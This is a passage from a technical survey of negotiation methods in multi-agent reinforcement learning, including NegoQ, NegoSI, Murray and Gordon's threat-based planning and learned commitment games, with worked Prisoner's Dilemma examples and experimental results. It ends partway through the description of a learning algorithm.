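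| Round | Agent 1's list | Agent 2's list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | DC, DD | CD, DD | DD |
| Other joint actions at least as good as DD | CC, DC | CC, CD | CC |

CC is the favourite of both agents, so it doesn't matter whose message comes first.

After acting, each agent updates its own table:

Q_i(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a) + α [r_i + γ Q_i(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the joint action the agents choose at the next state s′. Nash-Q and correlated-Q use an equilibrium value instead of the value of a′. A NegoQ agent has to know which joint action the agents took, but not the other agents' rewards.

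Suppose the agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and their Q-values start equal to the rewards. After the agents play CC and agree on it again, each agent's estimate for CC becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.9) = −1.09. If CC remains the agreed action and exploration also updates the other entries, every value settles at 9 below its reward. CC is then worth −10 to each agent, which equals the return from cooperating forever.

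### When there is no pure equilibrium

Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 wants to be where agent 2 is, agent 2 wants to be somewhere else, and whoever succeeds gets 1 while the other gets 0. One of them would always rather switch, so both rounds of questions end with empty lists.

NegoQ then looks for a meta equilibrium, a concept from the theory of metagames. A metagame is an imaginary version of the game in which agents choose rules for reacting to what the others do, instead of single actions. To find a meta equilibrium, the agents are put in some order, and each computes a threshold:

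min over earlier agents' actions, max over its own action, min over later agents' actions, of Q_i(s, a)

Each agent lists all joint actions worth at least its threshold, and the agents compare lists as before. Hu and colleagues prove that at least one joint action always meets every agent's threshold.

In the chasing game, the order decides who wins. If agent 1 comes first, agent 2 knows its location and can always avoid it, so agent 1's threshold is 0 and agent 2's is 1. Only the joint actions in which agent 2 escapes meet both thresholds. If agent 2 comes first, agent 1 catches it every time. By contrast, the game's mixed Nash equilibrium gives each agent a return of 1/2. The algorithm allows the order to be chosen in any way, including at random.

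### Cost and experiments

In the worst case, with n agents, the number of messages in each round of questions is proportional to (n − 1) times the number of joint actions. This product is 16 for two agents with four actions each, 128 for three agents with four actions each, and 31,104 for five agents with six actions each. Agents can avoid some messages, for instance by not asking about a joint action that another agent has already asked them about.

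When each agent had four actions, Hu and colleagues measured about 4 microseconds per negotiation with two agents and 30 with three. Computing a correlated or Nash equilibrium took between 129 microseconds and 15 milliseconds. Agents on separate machines would also have to wait for one another's answers, which takes much longer than 30 microseconds on most networks.

The main experiments used four grid worlds, two with two agents and two with three. Agents got a reward of 100 for reaching their goals, −10 for colliding or leaving the grid, and −1 for any other step. Two of the grids had barriers that blocked a move half the time. The researchers trained NegoQ, Nash-Q and four versions of correlated-Q for 50,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 50 times.

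With two agents, NegoQ did as well as the best of the other algorithms. In the grid without barriers, both agents learned to reach their goals in the optimal four steps, as they did with Nash-Q and two versions of correlated-Q. In the grid with barriers, the NegoQ agents came close to the equilibrium values of 3 steps for one agent and 3.5 for the other.

Only NegoQ learned stably in the three-agent grids. Its agents found equilibrium policies in both grids, taking 5, 4 and 6 steps in one and 4, 4 and 5 in the other. Nash-Q agents needed tens of steps per episode throughout training. NegoQ finished all 50 repeats in less than 1,000 seconds in each grid, while Correlated-Q took several hours and Nash-Q took more than a week.

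Hu and colleagues argue that the other algorithms fell short because agents that randomise can make clashing moves, and agents that face several equilibria can fail to converge on the same one. NegoQ avoids both problems because all the agents adopt the same pure joint action. A central program with access to all the Q-values could also avoid them by using a fixed rule to pick a pure equilibrium. The experiments don't compare NegoQ with such a program, so they show that it works without shared values, but not how much of its advantage comes from negotiation.

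One result also suggests that the agents divided the gains unevenly. In the two-agent grid with barriers, their rewards averaged about 32 and 28 over 50 runs, so the same agent must have taken the shorter route in most of them. Nash-Q and one version of correlated-Q produced the same gap, so NegoQ's preference for the earliest message may not be the cause.

Hu and colleagues also tested NegoQ in a pursuit game in which two hunters chased a randomly moving prey on a 5-by-5 grid. Both hunters received a reward of 200 when either caught it. Hunters using NegoQ caught the prey within a few steps, about as quickly as those using algorithms designed for teams, though one of those algorithms, joint-action learning, needed more than 70 steps when γ was 0.9. Since the hunters had identical rewards, the game tested coordination but not conflict resolution.

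NegoQ has no convergence proof. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* outlines the proof for Nash-Q, which shows that under its narrow conditions each update moves the Q-values closer to a fixed set of equilibrium values. Hu and colleagues say a proof for NegoQ is difficult because agents may select an equilibrium at one state, a dominating profile at another and a meta equilibrium at a third. A small change in one Q-value can also change which joint actions remain after the agents question each other, which makes the value used in the update jump.

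### Broken agreements

CC is not an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so in NegoQ it lasts only as long as the agents comply. An agent can see from its own Q-table what it could gain by cheating. In the repeated game with γ = 0.9, CC is worth −10 to agent 1, while defecting against a cooperating partner is worth −9. The difference is one unit of reward from that step, because the agents negotiate again at the next state and return to CC.

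NegoQ agents cannot deter a partner from breaking an agreement by threatening to defect forever, because their policies depend only on the current state. An agent that always agrees to CC and then defects gets 0 at every step, while its partner gets −3, for a total of −30. The partner doesn't learn to refuse CC, because it records its losses under DC, the joint action that took place, and its estimate for CC stays as high as before.

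Hu and colleagues prove that all three kinds of joint action they look for are symmetric meta equilibria, meaning they meet every agent's threshold whatever order the agents are put in. This guarantees a minimum payoff if everybody complies, but it doesn't remove the incentive to deviate, because the reaction rules that would punish a deviation exist only in the metagame, while in the actual game the agents move simultaneously. Hu and colleagues leave the problem of agents that deliberately break agreements to future work.

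*Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (Lee, Abate and Wooldridge, 2025) uses a stricter standard. It assumes that agents who talk before acting will keep a non-binding agreement if it is Pareto-efficient, credible and free of envy. A credible agreement has to be a Nash equilibrium, which excludes CC. An agreement is free of envy if all agents expect the same cost, which excludes both AA and BB in the meeting game. By this standard, neither game has an agreement that the agents can be relied on to reach and keep.

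### Speed and false answers

Lee and colleagues warn that communication can end in deadlock when several efficient outcomes are available. NegoQ avoids this by accepting the earliest message, which lets the faster agent choose the outcome. In the meeting game, AA and BB both remain after the questions, and agent 1 sends AA while agent 2 sends BB. If each is equally likely to be first, the rule works like a fair public coin, and agent 1 averages 2 while agent 2 averages 1.5. The rule would produce the Nash bargaining solution only if agent 1 were first three times out of four. If agent 1 has the faster connection, the agents always meet at A.

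A slower agent can make up for this by lying. Suppose agent 2 leaves AA off its list and answers "no" when agent 1 asks about it. Only BB remains, and agent 2 gets 2 every time. Agent 1 cannot check the answer, because NegoQ was designed to keep the agents' values private.

If agent 1 also lies and rejects BB, no equilibrium is left. The second round then fails too, because it compares other joint actions with the equilibria found in the first. The agents next look for meta equilibria. If they answer truthfully this time, AA and BB are both back on the list, whichever agent comes first in the order, and the choice again depends on speed. If they repeat their lies, the list is empty even though a meta equilibrium has been proved always to exist, and the algorithm has no rule for this case.

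Private preferences do not always cause such problems. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) analyses games in which players talk before choosing and each knows only its own values. It considers equilibria that remain stable even if the players can talk and renegotiate again. In all these equilibria, no alternative would be better for the players, even one imposed by a designer who knows their values and can force them to comply.

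In the meeting game, the agents could agree in advance to meet at A unless both say they prefer B. Agent 2 then gains nothing by misreporting its preference, and speed doesn't matter. But whoever sets the default decides which agent benefits when they disagree.

### Negotiating only where agents interact

NegoQ agents negotiate even when they are at opposite ends of a warehouse and cannot affect each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2015) restricts negotiation to the states where it is likely to matter. In its algorithm, NegoSI, each agent learns the best policy for an environment in which it is alone, and the reward to expect for each action, before the agents are put together.

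1. Each agent follows its single-agent policy as long as its rewards match what it learned alone.
2. If a reward differs, for example because of a collision, the agent marks that state and action as dangerous. It exchanges states and actions with the other agents and creates a separate Q-table for their joint state.
3. When it is about to take a dangerous action again, it checks with the others whether they are in such a joint state. If they are, the agents negotiate.
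4. After acting, the agent updates the joint table with its reward plus the discounted value of its best action at the next state, which it takes from its individual table.

Each entry in a new joint table starts as the sum of the agent's single-agent Q-value for its own action and a collision value learned on an empty 5-by-5 grid, where agents only had to avoid one another. Suppose two robots stand diagonally next to each other. The lower-left robot can make progress by going up or right, and the upper-right robot by going down or left. Up and left lead to the same square, as do right and down, so the collision value subtracts 10 from those combinations. The robots therefore start with two good candidates, up with down and right with left, before they have ever met at that spot.

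The negotiation is simpler than in NegoQ but less private. Each agent finds its best reply to every combination of the others' actions and takes the lowest value among these replies as its minimum. It then broadcasts all joint actions worth at least that much, along with their values. If no joint action is on every list, the agents use a meta equilibrium.

To choose among the remaining candidates, the agents discard those whose total value is below the average and take the one whose value varies least between agents. Zhou and colleagues intend this rule to be both fair and efficient, and it does stop faster agents from getting their way. But when there are only two candidates with different totals, the lower one is always below the average, so the variance has no effect. In the meeting game, AA has a total of 4 and BB a total of 3, so the agents always meet at A. If agent 2 triples its reported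 values, the totals become 6 and 7, and they meet at B. Agents can therefore gain by exaggerating their values in NegoSI, just as they can gain from false refusals in NegoQ.

Zhou and colleagues compared NegoSI with three algorithms on six grid worlds. CQ-learning also looks for the states where agents interfere with each other, but its agents then act greedily instead of negotiating. The other two were independent learners and a version of NegoQ, both starting from transferred Q-values. The table gives the average number of steps in the last of 2,000 episodes, over 50 runs. GWa3 has three agents and the other grids have two.

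| Grid | Optimal | CQ-learning | Independent | NegoQ | NegoSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 6 | 8.91 | 13.11 | 8.36 | 7.48 |
| SUNY | 10 | 10.70 | 10.38 | 12.98 | 10.92 |
| MIT | 18 | 19.81 | 18.67 | 19.81 | 21.29 |
| PENTAGON | 8 | 15.32 | 14.18 | 8.55 | 10.30 |
| GW_nju | 10 | 12.65 | 10.94 | 10.95 | 12.11 |
| GWa3 | 8 | 8.65 | 11.40 | 8.31 | 8.87 |

NegoSI took the fewest steps on only one grid, and the most on the MIT grid. Independent learners took the fewest steps on three, so negotiation was not always necessary. NegoSI did better on rewards, which also count collisions. It had the highest rewards on the three-agent grid, although CQ-learning and NegoQ took fewer steps there. It also ran faster than NegoQ on five of the six grids.

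The savings are much larger in a bigger environment. Zhou and colleagues simulated a warehouse on a 16-by-21 grid in which robots carried out randomly assigned tasks. They estimated that NegoQ would need about 4,291 gigabytes of memory for three robots with ten tasks each, compared with about 2 megabytes for NegoSI. They therefore compared NegoSI only with CQ-learning. Two robots with 30 tasks each needed 449.9 steps with NegoSI and 456.9 with CQ-learning. Three robots with ten tasks each needed 168.7 steps with NegoSI and 177.3 with CQ-learning. NegoSI thus shortened the routes by only 2% to 5%, but it cut average computing time by 38% with two robots and by 52% with three.

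NegoSI detects a conflict only if it changes an agent's immediate reward. If one robot takes the last free charging point and another runs out of power ten steps later, the first robot's rewards never change, so it does not start a negotiation. The algorithm can also involve too many agents, because a broadcast reaches robots that are not part of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues suggest limiting the broadcast's range.

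Limiting who talks can even improve the outcome. Lee and colleagues study agents that choose among identical resources and do worse when they share one. Suppose three agents each choose one of two machines. With no communication, each picks at random, and all three end up on the same machine a quarter of the time. If all three negotiate, at least two must share a machine, so any agreement leaves someone envious. If only two of them talk, they can agree to use different machines, which prevents all three from ending up on the same one. Neither of the two knows which machine the third will pick, so both expect to do equally well.

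### Later designs

*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent method, which applies only to agents with a shared reward. It addresses the problem seen in the Stag Hunt, where agents settle for a safe but worse joint action. At each state, the agents start from random tentative actions and revise them over many rounds until the actions stop changing. The agents have a fixed order, and each takes into account the tentative actions of those before it.

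The revisions follow a rule from statistics, Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of sample joint actions towards those with high Q-values while keeping the samples spread out. Sheng and colleagues prove that the agents converge to the best joint policy if there are finitely many joint actions and the agents know how the environment works. In the practical version, neural networks learn to produce the result of the negotiation directly, so the agents don't have to go through every round each time they act.

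In one test, three agents each chose a number between −10 and 10. The shared reward had a broad peak worth 0 and a narrow one worth 10. On the easiest setting, the new method averaged 9.60, and the best of five other algorithms averaged 9.54. With the narrow peak half as wide, the new method averaged 9.71, while none of the others got above 0. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar gains for a version of the method on simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. The convergence proof depends on a single Q-function that all the agents try to maximise, so it doesn't extend to games like the meeting game.

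Recent designs for agents with different rewards change what the agents exchange or how their agreements bind them. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) replaces proposals with a one-bit signal of whether an agent is content with the current joint policy. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents learn to propose actions and commit to them before acting, which also allows trades across time steps. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) keeps agreements non-binding. In each simulated year, regions make proposals, accept or reject them, and then choose their climate policies separately.

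## Negotiating a whole policy before acting

NegoQ agents cannot punish a partner that cheats, because their policies ignore past play. Agents that agree on a complete plan can include punishments in it. In Murray and Gordon's 2006 method, the agents discuss whole joint policies before they act. A proposal is valid only if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no agent has a reason to abandon it, whatever has happened so far. The agents then bargain over which valid policy to follow.

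The agents are planning rather than learning by trial and error. They know the transition probabilities and everyone's rewards from the start, and they use them to calculate good policies.

### Cooperation backed by threats

The method builds on the folk theorem, under which agents can sustain a good policy, if γ is high enough, by threatening to switch permanently to a worse equilibrium after any deviation. But in a game with several states, an agent that deviates can also put itself in a better position. Suppose a robot that breaks a deal can occupy the only charging station for 20 steps, gaining 1 per step, before the others can start a punishment that reduces its reward by 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, the robot gains 18.2 in discounted reward and loses 81.8. With γ = 0.9, it gains 8.8 and loses 1.2, so the threat doesn't deter it, although the same γ is high enough to sustain cooperation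 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

A folk theorem also exists for Markov games, but Murray and Gordon point out that it covers only discount factors so close to 1 that agents do not care which state a deviation leads to. They consider this much patience unrealistic for most practical problems. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) gives an algorithm for the same limit in games where the starting state eventually stops mattering. At lower discount factors, a designer has to work out which plans the available threats can support.

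A threat also works only if there are future steps in which to carry it out. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) describes a game that continues only while both agents cooperate, which gives each of them a reward of 1 per step. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the game ends. With a discount factor of γ = 2/3, cooperating forever is worth 3, so neither agent defects. But if the game has a known last step, both agents defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate one step earlier, and so on back to the start, no matter how long the game is. Researchers often train reinforcement learning agents in episodes of fixed length, and a planner that copied this setup would miss the cooperative equilibrium.

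### Sets of returns instead of single values

Ordinary dynamic programming stores one number per state, the highest return available from there. Murray and Gordon store a set V(s) of value vectors, each of which lists one return per agent. The algorithm also needs a punishment policy for each agent i, which has to be an equilibrium and should be worth as little as possible to i. Let V_i^pun(s) be its value to agent i. If the agents take the joint action a and then punish agent i, its return is

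Q_i^dev(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i^pun(s′)

When the plan recommends the joint action a, agent i can replace its own part of a with any other action. Its best return from cheating, V_i^dev(s, a), is the highest Q_i^dev over all its own actions, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The algorithm uses this number as a threshold.

1. Start each V(s) as a box that is certain to contain the returns of every equilibrium worth at least as much as the fallback. It runs from the fallback's value up to the highest reward divided by 1 − γ.
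2. For each joint action a, compute R(s, a) plus the discounted expected future returns, for every way of choosing vectors from the sets at the next states.
3. Discard every vector that gives some agent i less than V_i^dev(s, a).
4. Pool the remaining vectors for all joint actions and take the convex hull, which adds every weighted average of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the sets stop changing.

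The sets have to start too large, because the procedure can get stuck if they start too small. In the game from Gan and Majumdar, a set that contains only (0, 0) never grows, although the agents could get (3, 3).

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with DD as the punishment, the threshold V_i^dev for CC is −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating forever is worth −1/(1 − γ), so CC meets the threshold when γ is at least 1/2, the same condition found earlier.

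With γ = 0.9, the box runs from −20 to 0 for each agent, and the threshold for CC is −18. The best vector for CC is (−1, −1) after one pass and (−1.9, −1.9) after two. It then approaches (−10, −10), which is still well above the threshold. The efficient edge of the final set has corners at (−20, −5), (−10, −10) and (−5, −20). At the first corner, agent 2 exploits agent 1 in half of the steps, counting earlier steps more heavily, and agent 1 gets no more than it would from DD. Subgame perfection allows such lopsided plans, so the agents still have something to bargain over.

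With γ = 0.4, the threshold for CC is −1.33. The first pass keeps CC, because the box still includes futures worth 0 to both agents. By the second pass, the best equal future is worth −1, which makes CC worth −1.4, so the algorithm discards it. Unequal futures leave CC below the threshold for one agent or the other. After four passes, only DD is left.

### Why the coin toss has to be public

The convex hull in step 4 assumes public randomisation, which means the agents can draw a joint action or a plan at random in a way they can all check. Without a shared record of the draw, an agent could defect and falsely claim that the draw had selected its action. According to Murray and Gordon, agents without a trusted public source of randomness can simulate one with a cryptographic protocol.

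The agents also have to toss the coin after they reach the state where they need it. Suppose they play CC once with γ = 0.9 and then toss a coin between plans worth (−20, −5) and (−5, −20). Before the toss, each expects a future worth −12.5, so cooperating now is worth −12.25, which is above the threshold of −18. If they toss the coin before playing CC, the loser's future is worth −20. Cooperating is then worth −19 to the loser, which is below the threshold, so it defects.

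### Witness vectors

The exact algorithm is impractical because a computer cannot store arbitrary convex sets. The approximate version uses a fixed list of witness vectors, each of which assigns weights to the agents. For each state s and each witness vector w, the algorithm stores the value vector v in V(s) with the highest weighted sum v · w. The convex hull of these vectors approximates V(s).

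In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, suppose the agents use only the witness vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which pick out the best plan for each agent. The sets then settle on a line between (−10, −20) and (−20, −10), where the agents take turns exploiting each other. Choosing between the two endpoints with a fair coin gives each agent an expected −15. Mutual cooperation gives both agents −10, but the algorithm never stores it because it is not the best plan for either agent. Adding a third witness vector, (1, 1), recovers the exact edge.

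Every vector the approximation finds belongs to a real equilibrium, but it can miss good ones, and each omission shrinks the sets that later passes build on. An agent can focus its computation on plans it would like to propose by choosing witness vectors that favour itself.

### The two-phase protocol

The agents start negotiating with an agreed fallback. In the first phase, they take turns revealing equilibria they have computed. The other agents check that each revealed policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium and calculate its returns. An agent that names an invalid policy loses its turn. The phase ends once all the agents have passed in a row.

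In the second phase, the agents take turns proposing returns. Each proposal includes a revealed policy, or a random mixture of revealed policies, that produces those returns.

1. Every agent except the proposer accepts or refuses.
2. If all accept, they carry out the proposal.
3. If some refuse, those who accepted leave the talks with their returns fixed at the proposed level. Every later proposal must give them exactly that.
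4. After each message, the talks break down with a small probability ε. The agents still negotiating then get their fallback returns, while those who have left keep what they accepted.

For two agents, this is the version of Rubinstein's game with a risk of breakdown, so rational agents settle close to the Nash bargaining solution. With three or more agents, the rule about leaving is important, because if everyone had to accept the same offer, almost any division could be an equilibrium. Suppose three agents divide a gain of 1, and the proposer offers y to each of the other two. If one accepts and leaves with y while the other refuses, the refuser and the proposer divide the remaining 1 − y. The refuser proposes next and would get δ(1 − y)/(1 + δ), where δ = 1 − ε. The proposer sets y equal to this amount, so y = δ/(1 + 2δ). With ε = 0.01, the other agents get 0.332 each and the proposer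 gets 0.336.

The final policy may give an agent more than the fixed return it accepted. Murray and Gordon therefore assume that, in games with three or more agents, each agent can lower its own return by any amount without affecting the others. This is true of a trader who can throw away money, but not of a robot in a narrow corridor, which would delay everyone behind it by wasting time. If an agent fails to lower its return as agreed, all the agents switch to the fallback.

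The protocol also assumes that everyone observes the state and all past actions. Murray and Gordon do not expect their assumptions to hold in every game, but they say the conditions are easy to check.

An agent can gain by revealing only some of the equilibria it knows. Suppose agent 1 has computed the whole edge in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agent 2 knows only DD. Agent 1 can reveal a single plan worth (−8, −14). Agent 2 accepts because it gains 6 over the fallback, although it would have got −10 if either agent had revealed mutual cooperation. Murray and Gordon saw the same effect in experiments when they limited one agent's computation. An agent with enough computing power can protect itself by finding and revealing better plans, so self-interest also spreads the computing work among the agents.

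Subgame perfection does not account for the possibility that the agents negotiate again. After a defection, both agents would do better by agreeing to forget it and return to CC than by carrying out the punishment. If they expect to do this, the threat of DD does not deter defection. The design therefore depends on the agents not reopening the negotiation after one of them defects.

### The robot and the supply chain

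In Murray and Gordon's first experiment, two agents shared a two-wheeled robot, each controlling the speed of one wheel. Each agent had its own list of landmarks for the robot to visit in a repeating cycle. Every second, each agent could stop its wheel or run it at 0.45 or 0.9 metres per second, which gave nine joint actions. There were about 25,000 states, and γ was 0.99. The fallback and all the punishments were "always stop", since either agent could keep the robot from going anywhere.

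With two witness vectors, the agents found two selfish paths and chose between them with equal probability. With 4 to 32 vectors, they found a cooperative path. Planning with 32 took a few hours on a desktop computer of the time.

In the second experiment, two suppliers drove trucks along a line of six locations, including four warehouses and an assembly shop. The shop needed five parts in a nearly fixed order to build an engine, and it paid only for parts it could use immediately. Each truck carried one part at a time, and neither supplier could provide all the parts. A supplier could retire and sell its truck, which ended the game. In the fallback, both suppliers retired at once.

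The agents coordinated by calculation rather than training, so that one would fetch part E while the other delivered part D. Murray and Gordon ran the planner with two, four and eight witness vectors. Using more vectors made the estimate of the efficient outcomes more accurate and brought the final policy closer to the Nash bargaining solution. Even the plans made with fewer vectors had no obvious flaws, so the extra computation mostly changed how the suppliers divided the profit.

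The experiments show that the method can find cooperative plans in games far larger than a payoff table, but they do not compare it with a different planner or with agents that learn separately. Munoz de Cote and Littman compared their egalitarian algorithm, which also uses threats to support cooperation, with an algorithm that computes a correlated equilibrium at each state. They tested both on five grid games, and both had full knowledge of the game. The table gives the two agents' returns.

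| Game | Equilibrium at each state | Plan with threats |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

The largest difference is in the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both agents rushed for the shared goal in the centre, only one would succeed. Each could instead walk slightly further to a private goal. The equilibrium algorithm sent both to the centre. When the agents could make threats, one waited beside the shared goal until the other reached its private goal, and they swapped roles from round to round. In the asymmetric game, threats made the division equal but raised the total by only 0.2.

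These agents played infinitely many rounds and cared about their average return, so a punishment in later rounds could always outweigh a gain from cheating. These are the best conditions for threats, and the results would be weaker for impatient agents. The gains came from planning with threats rather than from exchanging proposals, because the agents did not negotiate.

### The cost of more agents

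Storing sets takes much more memory than storing single values. The work in each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Adding agents multiplies the number of joint actions and adds a dimension to every set. Abreu and Sannikov (2014) proved that in a repeated game with two agents, the set of equilibrium returns has at most three corners per joint action, or 12 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With γ = 0.9, the Prisoner's Dilemma set has four corners: the three on the efficient edge and DD. No such limit exists with three agents. *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives an example of a set with infinitely many corners, so no finite list of value vectors could describe it exactly.

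Later researchers have mostly worked on making the approximation reliable. Mac Dermed and Isbell, in *Solving Stochastic Games* (2009), object that Murray and Gordon's version may never finish and that its error is unbounded. They surround each set with a slightly larger shape with a bounded number of sides, so the algorithm never discards a valid plan. They stop the algorithm when no set shrinks by more than a chosen amount ε₁. In the resulting plan, no agent can gain more than ε₁/(1 − γ) by deviating. The computation grew linearly with the number of states, but was practical only up to about 15 joint actions and four agents.

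*Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues, 2011) sped this up by using the same set of directions for the sides of every shape. The algorithm then stores only how far out each side lies, and it can average the sets of several next states by averaging these distances. It was about 240 times faster on random games with two agents and two actions each, and it could handle more agents. By default, it uses the harshest possible punishment, which the punishing agents may not want to carry out. The paper also describes a version that uses only credible threats.

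Yeltekin, Cai and Judd (2017), in *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games*, compute one approximation that contains every equilibrium return and another that contains only equilibrium returns. The gap between the two bounds the error. The method uses each agent's worst return left in the set at the next state as the threat against that agent, so the user does not have to supply punishments.

Gan and Majumdar argue that the two follow-ups by MacDermed and his coauthors lack the formal analysis to support their main claims. They prove that their own version finds a nearly optimal correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator privately recommends actions to each agent. They scale the rewards so that returns span a range of 1. When γ is 0.9 and the plan may fall short of the best by up to 0.05, with agents gaining at most 0.1 by deviating, their version needs at most about 8 million passes per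 state for two agents and 1.7 billion for three. These worst-case limits grow exponentially with the number of agents, but a modified version avoids this growth in games where only a few agents act at each state.

Policies that ignore history would not make the problem easier. Gan and Majumdar prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a nearly optimal equilibrium in such policies, even for two agents and three steps.

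### What a learner would have to estimate

None of these algorithms learns from experience, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a valid planning method may not be usable for learning. A learner would need to estimate the transition probabilities and all the agents' rewards, including the rewards for actions that nobody is supposed to take. It would also need the value of the fallback and of every punishment at every state. Agents that follow a successful plan never carry out the punishments, so they would gather little data on the threats that the plan depends on. If they instead asked one another for their rewards, an agent could exaggerate what it gains by cheating to get a better offer.

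Small errors can also have large effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.5, cooperating forever and defecting are both worth exactly −2, so CC passes the test. At γ = 0.499, every plan fails except DD, which is worth about −3.99 to each agent. An error of 0.01 in the estimated reward for cooperating has the same effect at γ = 0.5. A tolerance like Mac Dermed and Isbell's helps. An agent can gain only 0.004 by cheating at γ = 0.499, so a planner that ignores gains below 0.01 would keep CC, but the agents must then be willing to pass up that gain.

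## Training agents to propose and to commit

Murray and Gordon's planner needs a complete model of the game, because it has to check that every punishment would deter cheating. If the environment enforces agreements, the agents need no punishments. They can then learn by trial and error what to propose and when to accept.

### Contracts between pairs and teams

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) tested binding contracts in a three-player game called Gifting. Each player starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, it gives one of them to another player or throws it away. Once no player has chips of its own colour left, the player with the most chips gets a reward of 1, or shares it if there is a tie. A gift helps only the player that receives it, so independent learners soon threw all their chips away and got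 1/3 each. Two players that exchanged gifts would get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing.

At every step, each player could offer a contract that named a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two players' offers matched, the environment let them take only the agreed actions. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently reached a two-way draw against the third. When all three could sign, they competed for a place in the winning pair and their rewards kept fluctuating. The rewards in this game always add up to 1, so contracts shifted reward from the third player to the pair and could not raise social welfare.

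Agreement is rare at first because the two offers must be identical. Two agents with four actions each have 16 joint actions to choose from, so random offers match only once in 16 attempts on average.

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained five agents to form teams and divide the gains. Each agent had a weight, and a team with a total weight of at least 15 earned a fixed reward. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a way to split the reward. If any member of that team refused, either a new proposer was chosen at random or the negotiation ended and no agent received anything.

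The trained agents received 20.3% of the reward on average. When a hand-written bot designed to seek shares in proportion to weight replaced one of them, the bot received 17.8%. Five agents that share one reward cannot average more than 20% each, so the first figure must be slightly too high, but the 2.5-point gap between the two figures is much larger than this error.

Bachrach and colleagues also compared the agents' shares with their Shapley values. In this game, an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival gives the team enough weight. If three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats and governing takes at least 50, any two can govern together, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The trained agents' shares were close to their Shapley values, but when power was very unequal, the strong agents got less than their Shapley value and the weak ones got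 more.

In a second version, the agents formed teams by walking to marked areas of a grid. The agent with the highest weight lost much of its share if it started far from these areas, because the others had time to make a deal without it.

### The Markov commitment game

These agents divided a fixed reward, and their episode ended as soon as they agreed. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and colleagues instead add negotiation to every step of a Markov game. The agents observe the state s and go through three stages.

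1. Each agent i announces a proposal m_i, which is one of its own actions. The proposals together form a joint plan m.
2. Each agent sees the plan and decides whether to commit to it.
3. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses an action separately.

The agents then receive their rewards and move to the next state, which both depend only on the current state and the joint action. Since each agent proposes only its own part, the proposals always combine into a plan, and the agents don't have to make matching offers. But they cannot make counteroffers at the same step, and a single refusal cancels the plan for everyone.

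Each agent learns three policies. The proposal policy φ_i(m_i | s) chooses its part of the plan, and the commitment policy ψ_i(c_i | s, m) decides whether to commit (c_i = 1) or refuse (c_i = 0). The action policy π_i(a_i | s) chooses its action when there is no deal. If φ and π stand for all the agents' policies together and p(s, m) is the probability that everyone commits to m, the value of a state to agent i is

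V_i(s) = Σ_m φ(m | s) [p(s, m) Q_i(s, m) + (1 − p(s, m)) Σ_a π(a | s) Q_i(s, a)]

The last sum is the agent's disagreement point at that state. The agents learn how to act without a deal while they learn to negotiate, so the designer doesn't set this point.

### Why cooperation becomes stable

Suppose both agents in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma propose C and commit to CC. Each refuses any plan in which it alone would cooperate, and plays D if there is no deal. Each gets −1, and agent 1 cannot do better by changing its behaviour.

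- If it proposes D, agent 2 refuses the plan and plays D, so agent 1 gets −2 at best.
- If it refuses to commit to CC, agent 2 also plays D, with the same result.
- If it changes only its action policy, nothing happens, because the agents never use that policy.

Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the commitment game. An agent can safely propose C because the proposal takes effect only if the other agent also commits.

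Commitments make mutual cooperation stable, but the agents still have to learn to reach it, because DD remains an equilibrium too. If agent 2 always proposes D and always plays D, agent 1 gets at most −2 whatever it does. Agent 1 would lose nothing by proposing C, as long as it refused to cooperate alone, but it would gain nothing until agent 2 changed its behaviour.

### How each policy improves

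The learning algorithm, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), first fits each agent's Q-values to the returns from recent episodes. It then adjusts the three policies in the directions that should raise the agent's return.

The update for the action policy uses only the steps at which the agents failed to agree. It favors actions with higher estimated returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents therefore learn to defect (D), as independent learners do. The update doesn't account for how the fallback affects later deals, so it gives an agent no direct incentive to adopt a threatening fallback to get better terms.

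The update for the commitment policy has two terms.

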